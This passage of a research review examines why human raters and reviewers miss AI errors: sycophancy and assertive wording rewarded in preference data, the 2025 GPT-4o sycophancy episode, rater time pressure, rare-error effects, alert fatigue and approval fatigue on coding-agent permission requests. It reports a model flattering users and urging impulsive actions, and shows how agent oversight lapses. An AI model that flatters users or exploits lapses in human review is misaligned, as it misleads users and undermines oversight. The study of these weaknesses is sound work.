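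But the size of the effect has hardly changed since 2023. Excluding ties, labellers preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These rates are close to the 56% that a feature with a weight of 0.24 would produce. The newer analysis mainly changes how to interpret the effect, because much of the agreement labellers rewarded was with users who were right. Its main breakdown also leaves out invalid factual claims, which would most closely match the wrong answers in the reviewing experiments.

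### Assertive wording and missed errors

Confident wording can affect any answer, while agreement matters only if the user has already expressed a view. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied confidence by giving several models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers then checked the responses for factual mistakes and other errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

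| Style | Factual errors flagged by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error they flagged was real, crowdworkers missed roughly 90% of the errors in assertive responses and just over 40% of those in cautious ones. Cautious responses contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

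The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 responses in each style, and they weren't strictly neutral judges. By a rough calculation, the gap between the errors they found and the ones crowdworkers flagged was 17 points wider for assertive responses, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 32. So assertive wording probably hid errors, but it's uncertain how many. We also can't tell from the averages whether crowdworkers became worse at spotting mistakes or just less willing to flag anything, because the averages don't show how many flags were correct.

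Hosking and colleagues set no deadline, but they paid annotators £0.60 for each pair of responses, which rewards speed. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which implies that annotators typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. They were instructed to use Google or Wikipedia to check facts. The experiment didn't vary the pay, so we can't tell how many errors people would have caught with more time.

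A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. They were paid half as much per pair, so they had even less time. Refusals lowered these ratings the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. More assertive responses got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness could have raised the ratings, or good responses could have sounded more assertive.

### Penalties for sounding unsure

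Raters seem to reward confident answers because they dislike doubt, not because they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express certainty, such as "I'm certain", or doubt, such as "I think". Raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also slightly preferred plain responses to emphatic ones.

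Raters' preference for confident answers might partly be good judgement. When Zhou and colleagues had models answer exam questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic answers 53%. A rater who can't check an answer has some reason to avoid a hedged one. But if training teaches the model to drop its hedges without making it more accurate, future raters and users lose a useful warning.

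They do seem to use that warning. In another part of the research, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities with the opening words of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on both plain and emphatic answers nearly 90% of the time, but looked up about 90% of the hedged ones. People can therefore accept a model's mistakes when it states them without hedging, even if it doesn't claim to be certain.

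A reward model may exaggerate the raters' dislike of hedging. Zhou and colleagues tested one trained on these datasets, and it gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting scores to preferences, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but their actual preference was far weaker. However, the test used fragments such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so the penalty for hedging in a complete response could be much smaller.

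Newer reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Because these results come from models, they confirm that the bias persists in the training signal but don't show whether today's raters still have it.

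### Users' approval and the GPT-4o update

Feedback comes from both paid raters and ordinary users. Paid raters follow instructions, usually judge answers to someone else's requests, and may be timed. Users who click a thumbs-up, by contrast, have no duty to check the answer, often hold the belief it addresses, and can stop at any time.

The preference for agreement varied between datasets. Chatbot Arena's votes come from users, who favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims by 23.4 points. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who judged responses as if they had written the requests, favoured it by 3.4 points. The Community Alignment annotators, recruited across five countries to represent diverse values, slightly favoured disagreement. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9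 in HH-RLHF. The datasets also contain different requests and responses, so these gaps can't all be due to who did the judging. Still, they are a good reason not to treat user votes as evidence about paid raters.

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model involved users' approval. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

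The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It says this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and users' clicks score it two points above. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. At 60%, it is 0.2 points ahead, although the scores from each signal are the same.

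OpenAI's tests before release also relied on users' approval. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

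This is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model behave worse. It is weaker evidence about how much the clicks contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company also didn't say how much of the main reward signal came from human raters. Nobody had put these users under time pressure, so the episode doesn't show what hurried raters would reward.

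### Timers for paid raters

News reports describe time pressure on paid raters. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a Bloomberg investigation of contractors who rated Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. The contractors sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task. One type of task was to compare an answer with source sentences, and Google warned them in its instructions that answers might misrepresent the evidence or add to it.

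Longer limits can be tight too. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes The Guardian's interview with a rater who worked on Gemini, Google's family of models. Her time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Ten of Google's AI trainers told the newspaper they had grown disillusioned, and tighter deadlines were among their complaints.

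At 240 words a minute, a 500-word response takes about two minutes to read. If a task has two such responses, halving a 30-minute timer cuts the time left for checking and rating from 26 minutes to 11. Eleven minutes is still much longer than Hosking's crowdworkers seem to have spent, but it might not be enough for a technical answer with a dozen factual claims.

Many people may work under such conditions. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors, but the actual number isn't public.

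These reports show that some raters had short or shrinking time limits. They are based on workers' accounts and leaked documents at one company, and they don't compare the accuracy of labels before and after a limit changed. They also don't show how many of the resulting ratings were used to train models rather than only to evaluate them.

### When the rater's state changes the label

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how far a shared bias could distort the labels if it came from raters' mood, attention or exhaustion. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater in an ordinary state prefers response A, f the share of labels from raters in an altered state, and δ the change in their preference. The average preference is then

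p₀ + fδ

In one example, 20% of labels come from raters in an altered state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose A. This raises the average rate of choosing A from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels of the same kind will make the 53% estimate more precise but won't bring it back to 50%.

A reward model that fits this average scores A 0.12 points higher than B. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of the model producing A rather than B by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training won't follow this formula exactly, but the formula shows how a shift too small to notice in the labels could become noticeable in the model's answers.

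Labels from raters who share working conditions are also less informative than the same number of labels from independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

The same arithmetic would apply to haste if hurried raters pick the confident answer more often, with f as the share of hurried labels and δ as the extra preference for confidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Most of the public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation, not from preference labelling.

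Their paper proposes an audit and a pilot but reports no new human data. The pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model and measure the emotional style of the responses. It could show whether the measures work, but not that raters' states caused any difference between the versions. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters prefer validation more as their exposure to distressing material builds up, would require companies' private records.

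### Ratings without a stable preference

Some labels may not reflect any settled opinion, even when the rater isn't tired or upset. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often answer because they were asked to, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. Most of their evidence comes from reanalysing two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, though they also ran a small new survey.

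In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases where someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. In 57% of these cases, they judged that the content gave people no basis for a stable preference. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so 57% is not an estimate of how many labels overall lack a real preference behind them.

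In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the new survey, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent ratings to equivalent requests. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because inconsistent raters tended to see less harm.

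Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a directional bias, but part of it could come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 will look consistent and strict. Careless raters will spread their ratings over the whole scale, so they will look inconsistent and lenient when most of the requests are harmful.

The researchers also found that raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. Temporary influences such as haste or fatigue might explain some of the rest, and the researchers mention that time pressure encourages snap judgements. But they didn't measure time pressure, and their datasets contain ratings of satisfaction and harm, not decisions about whether a confident answer is true. Their results show that labels can be unreliable for reasons other than time pressure, and that more time might not help raters who have no preference.

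### The missing timing data

To link haste to the acceptance of confident errors, researchers need a dataset that records which answers were wrong, who gave each label, and how long each label took. Public preference datasets seldom have all three. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that timestamps are often available and rater IDs sometimes are, but that workload, breaks and time on task usually aren't. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because both contain several ratings of similar material by the same person. They note that more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or timing information they needed.

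With both IDs and timestamps, researchers could count how many labels a person had already given in a session and use the gaps between labels to estimate roughly how long each one took. None of the analyses here relates either measure to whether people accepted confident errors. The closest evidence comes from evaluators who all had the same time limit and from studies of long batches of labels, which mostly involve simpler judgements.

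Timestamps on old labels could also be misleading, because raters are quick when one response is obviously better. Fast labels may therefore be more accurate on average even if hurrying people makes them less accurate. A company could avoid this problem by adding pairs of answers with a known right answer to its ordinary queue, randomly assigning raters a short or long time limit, and varying whether the wrong answer sounds confident. It could also test whether time pressure changes the effect of explanations by showing some answers without their supporting arguments.

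### What human labels still do in 2026

Training still depends on human labels for tasks without verifiable rewards. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less central, but say it remains central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation. These areas have few automatic checks, so a rater's mistake is harder to catch.

But AI systems now supply a growing share of preference labels. For example, GPT-4o provided preference ratings for Tulu 3, the open model in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's proposed pilot. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect an AI judge, but it can pass on a bias it learned from tired or rushed people.

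An automated judge can also acquire a bias towards agreement from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose grading criteria emphasised or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had selected as likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. Across 14 finished models, placing a matching profile of the user before the question raised it by about 7 points without further training. Better working conditions for raters might therefore improve the labels but leave much of the sycophancy in place.

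## Long review queues: medical alerts, annotation batches and agent permission requests

Deadlines and raters' quotas limit the time for each judgement, but the number of items to review can matter even when people can spend as long as they like on each one.

*Queue & AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model of people who check AI drafts, in which every minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue. An extra minute of checking adds 5 minutes of total delay if 5 drafts are waiting, and 100 minutes if 100 are waiting. A sensible reviewer therefore lets more drafts through unchecked as the queue grows. In the model, reviewers also let more through when risky drafts become more common, which is when checking would be most useful.

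### Three reasons to miss errors in a long queue

People may miss errors in long queues for several reasons besides the time checking takes, and these reasons lead to different predictions. Their attention may decline over a session. They may learn from a run of good items that the next one is probably fine. Or they may miss errors simply because errors are rare, even if the reviewers are fresh and knew the error rate from the start.

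| Explanation | When people miss most errors | What changes | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining attention | Late in a session, however common errors are | Discrimination falls | A rest |
| Learning that most items are fine | After a run of correct items | The acceptance threshold falls | Seeing an error |
| Rarity | From the first item, if people know the error rate | The acceptance threshold is low throughout | More frequent errors |

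A company could test these predictions by planting errors at random points in a queue, varying the error rate, telling some reviewers the rate in advance and giving some a break. In most real queues, errors are rare, sessions are long and good items come in long runs, so a high miss rate late in the day fits all three explanations.

### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues provided the classic evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect with baggage X-rays, driving hazards and medical images.

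It also seems to affect experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share with cancer at about 1%. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session. The table includes d′ and c, calculated from the percentages. Passing a mammogram as clear counts as acceptance.

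| Setting | Healthy mammograms passed | Cancers missed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% with cancer | 80% | 30% | 1.4 | −0.16 |
| Laboratory, 50% with cancer | 73% | 12% | 1.8 | 0.28 |

The radiologists were more willing to call a mammogram normal in the clinic than in the laboratory. They also seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases in the clinic, but with only 50 cancers that difference could easily be chance. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those 7 weren't too faint to see. Cancer was rarer in the clinic, but the radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

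Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one shifted substantially, but how well they told targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The shift was larger when people were told after each item whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Most reviewers of AI output get no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger shifts, a sign of publication bias.

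Time limits did not significantly change the size of the shift, so these experiments give no evidence that hurrying makes rarity more harmful. But *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster of their own accord when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are slips they will correct if they get the chance.

The effects of rarity and poor attention can be hard to separate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. For some people, half of the displays contained a T, and for others only a tenth did. After a quarter of the searches, people said whether they had been thinking about the task. Those looking for rare targets missed a larger share of them, but in most of the analyses rarity explained little once the researchers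 accounted for mind wandering.

Dewis and colleagues concluded that when targets are rare, people's minds probably wander, which makes them miss targets, and that rarity also has some direct effect. But their participants got no feedback, and Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that the usual threshold shift is smaller without it. Mind wandering might therefore explain less of the effect in tasks where people get feedback.

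### Two hundred mammograms without a break

The laboratory research on vigilance that Klein and Feltmate review suggests that misses should increase as a session goes on. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in English breast screening in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. They analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from over a million women, and counted how many women each expert had assessed since their last break of at least 20 minutes.

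As experts read mammograms from 200 consecutive cases, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women in whom they found cancer did not change significantly. In part of the data, two experts read the same mammograms in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the decline wasn't simply due to later cases being healthier.

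Experts' ability to tell cancerous mammograms from healthy ones stayed about the same, but they became more willing to pass a mammogram as clear. Since most women are healthy, this made them more accurate overall. A break partly reversed the shift. That is odd if experts had only learned that cancer is rare, since they would be unlikely to forget it in 20 minutes. Perhaps a run of healthy mammograms temporarily affects even people who know the true rate.

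The result doesn't rule out a modest loss of detection. For every five extra cases, the estimated odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their findings with a Norwegian study in which detection fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, but their estimate implies a fall of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two studies may not conflict.

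These experts also set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. A reviewer who can do neither might tire sooner.

### Medical alerts

Doctors dismiss most of the automatic warnings they receive. Dismissing a warning and accepting an AI recommendation are each usually the quickest way to get on with the work, and people will do either if they have learned that stopping to check is rarely worth the time. However, a high dismissal rate doesn't show that doctors would also accept wrong AI answers, because dismissing a warning means ignoring the machine rather than following it.

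Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, who received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. The results for reminders are clearer because the clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall.

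| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| Share of repeats 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |

A repeat is a reminder the clinician had already received about the same patient that year. If repetition matters more than workload, clinicians have probably learned which alerts to ignore, and seeing fewer patients wouldn't make them more attentive. Likewise, someone reviewing AI output could become careless even in a short queue if most of the warnings were pointless.

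But visits per year is a crude measure of workload, because a clinician with few visits may work one very busy day a week. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study that measured daily workload more closely. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and dismissed more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses, so it can't show that the alerts caused the difference.

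In the data from Ancker and colleagues, low acceptance may be a cause of repeated reminders as well as a result of them, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may well appear again at the next visit. Some repeats also deserve dismissal, for instance when the patient has already refused the vaccine. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats.

Suppose a clinician ignores every repeated reminder and accepts new ones at the same rate as before. If repeats rise from 20% to 40% of the total, new reminders fall from 80% to 60%, and overall acceptance falls by a quarter. The estimate in the table implies a larger fall, of about a third (1 − 0.9⁴). Repeats may therefore also make clinicians less attentive to new reminders, but the interval for the fall runs from about 18% to 45%, which includes the 25% expected without any loss of attention.

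Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no general decline in acceptance with time alone, though they cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They could not check which dismissals were mistakes, so their figures on ignored alerts do not show how often clinicians missed something important.

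### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

Labelling text resembles reviewing AI answers more than reading X-rays does. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After some training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over ten weeks.

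The students' runs of identical labels grew from an average length of about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, with the clearest increase in two students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling on autopilot. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Roughly converted, any two students gave the same label about 94% of the time at first and about 70% at the end.

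But attentive annotators would produce runs of about this length too. In the finished dataset, 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If they came in random order, the chance that a label matches the one before it would be

0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43² ≈ 0.38

and the average run would be 1 / (1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. With only 5% positive tweets and the rest split evenly, it would be about 1.8. A few batches with fewer positive tweets could therefore explain the longer runs.

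The fall in agreement has other possible explanations. Agreement was 0.98 for the roughly 900 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. They spread their work out more in the later batches, some of which coincided with tests and the end of the semester. The software hid the students' labels from each other, but they may well have been sitting together when they labelled the same tweets within a minute. If they talked about the tweets, the early agreement was artificially high.

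They also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but speed had no clear relationship with agreement.

A study this small can show that these three students' labelling changed and that timestamps can help investigate why, but not how often this happens to annotators in general. If runs were equally likely to get longer or shorter, all three students' runs would get longer by chance one time in eight. The students also did the batches in the same order, so the effect of time can't be separated from the effect of each batch's content. Agreement between the students doesn't show that their labels were accurate either, since three tired people can agree on the wrong label.

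### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents that write code may ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to these requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

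Even careful users could produce this figure, since a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests if only 1% are dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything they see. However, people often reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so these rejections are weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers review agent permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers approved it 86.4% of the time. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

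A company could easily miss such a decline in its approval logs. Suppose a reviewer starts by approving 97% of safe commands and 83% of dangerous ones. If the reviewer's threshold for approval then falls until they approve 95% of dangerous commands, but their ability to tell the two apart stays the same, their approval rate for safe commands rises only to about 99.5%.

The test has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been people who click quickly, so the length of the session may not fully explain their lower catch rate. Either tiredness or learning could explain the decline. The rarity of these commands couldn't explain it alone, but it may help explain why testers caught so few of them even early on. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check,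 which blocked 89% of the same commands.

According to Anthropic's figures, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that people still see. The figures don't show how a user's approval rate changes over months of experience.

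*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a visible mistake makes people more careful. The researchers gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a hidden defect that the supplied checks missed in the other two. Participants missed 43 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

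Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would fit the idea that people quickly go back to expecting good work. But the 11 tasks came from just six people, and 1 in 11 is far below the overall catch rate of 39%. One correct task is unlikely to make people so much less careful than usual, so part of the gap is probably chance. On the whole, participants caught about as many hidden defects before a visible failure as after one.

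They also caught more in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Over six tasks, any effect of tiredness must have been smaller than the benefit of practice and feedback.

### Feeling tired and missing errors

People who supervise AI say their state affects how they check its work. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users before their experiment. One said they put in less thought when rushing, and another said they might not even notice doing so when very busy. In the experiment, participants' physiological arousal declined over the session but didn't differ reliably between the defects they caught and the ones they missed.

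People may also feel little strain because they have stopped checking, which may be true of the medical students who missed dangerous prescriptions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said their system's alerts caused no fatigue because staff didn't rely on them.

### Long queues and explanations

None of these studies varied queue length and explanation quality together. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) varied how an interface presented an agent's work. When the interface stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change. Saving time could be valuable in a long queue, but the extra confidence might be harmful if it leads tired reviewers to stop checking sooner.

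An easy extension of Anthropic's test would place the dangerous command early or late in the session, with or without a reassuring explanation from the agent. With 1,053 testers split evenly among the four conditions, and catch rates like those in the original test, it would have 80% power to detect an interaction of about 11 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the whole fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%.

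## Changes to the review process that have been tested

Shorter queues and longer deadlines cost money. Researchers have mostly tested changes that keep the workload the same and change what reviewers see or when they see it. The alien-puzzle experiments tested the order of advice with and without timers, but the other main experiments below did not vary workload or time pressure, so their results may not hold for busy reviewers.

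### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and pushes a person to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". It warns that too much disruption can add to cognitive load.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. For a quarter of the meals, it picked the wrong ingredient to replace.

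Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while a message indicated that the AI was processing the image. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
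| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps lowered the false acceptance rate by 16 points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must also have followed correct advice less often; the averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. By that rough calculation, d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and people became less willing to accept advice in general.

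Other kinds of friction may only make people more cautious. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people got advice with a permanent disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the answer only implied. It concludes that friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The results of the three forcing steps did not differ significantly, but the steps take different amounts of time. A 30-second wait adds 100 minutes to a day of 200 items. Answering first also takes time, and *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) interprets the alien-puzzle results as a reason to show advice first when time is short. The button adds almost no time, but a hurried reviewer might click it for every item.

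Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The forcing steps reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57% among high scorers and from 50% to 37% among low scorers. Only the drop among high scorers was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that high scorers benefited more, but a rough 95% interval for the difference between the two drops runs from −15 to +29 points, which includes zero. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

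People rated the forcing designs as more complex but not more difficult. High scorers also trusted and liked them less. Across all designs, people caught fewer errors with the ones they trusted and preferred, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to choosing a review tool.

### Evidence within easy reach

Slowing people down helps only if they have something to check the advice against. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two source documents in the same window as an AI's verdict on a claim. The 208 participants each judged eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

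Everyone could open the documents, and the groups differed only in the explanation they saw. One group saw an argument for the AI's verdict, another saw what had raised or lowered the AI's certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | c | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
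| None | 73% | 36% | 1.0 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Argument for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 1.0 | −0.22 | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 1.0 | −0.05 | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to acceptance. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have the evidence. That may be true, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that having it protected anyone. It is also possible that arguments slightly increased acceptance of wrong verdicts. If judgements were independent, the 95% interval for this effect would run from about −4 to +12 points.

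The experiment shows that people will look at evidence that is one click away. Only three participants never opened a document, whereas people in earlier research followed links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time. Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's explanation in 52%. Participants who trusted the AI more used the evidence less.

Participants who saw explanations opened fewer documents, and a busy reviewer might skip even more of them. Everyone had five minutes per claim, which was probably generous, since the average session took 30 minutes including the instructions and questionnaire. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. In a real queue the research would take time, so reviewers would probably choose that option less often.

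### An AI assistant for fact-checkers

Google DeepMind tested showing raters an AI's evidence with and without its conclusions (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). Paid raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of this output.

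The table covers the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant's verdict was right for 60.5% of them. The 45% figure is calculated from the other averages.

| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

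Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters rely on it too much, and their error rate on sentences the AI got wrong rose from 38% to about 55%. If agreeing with the AI's verdict counts as acceptance, quotations alone raised d′ from about 0.9 to 1.2. The full output left d′ at about 1.0 and made raters much more willing to agree.

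All the forms of assistance slowed raters down, and quotations slowed them more than most of the others did. Jain and colleagues paid raters by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity, whereas a quota puts quantity first. A bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance on the full output.

The benefit of quotations also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided raters judged 74% of these difficult sentences correctly, up from 67%, and quotations no longer helped significantly. Showing raters the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy to 70%.

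A team can also use the AI's confidence to reduce the number of sentences people check. Jain and colleagues let the AI decide every sentence on which it was confident and sent the other 280 of 1,918 (15%) to people. Accuracy was 89.3%, or 91.3% with quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where it was confident, so more than half of its errors would never reach a person. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which may have inflated the measured accuracy.

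### Choosing between answers, or doing part of the task

Raters might resist a wrong AI verdict more easily if they saw several possible answers or had to work out part of the answer themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing the AI's two best answers helped people when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. Having people answer parts of the task themselves did not produce this imbalance.

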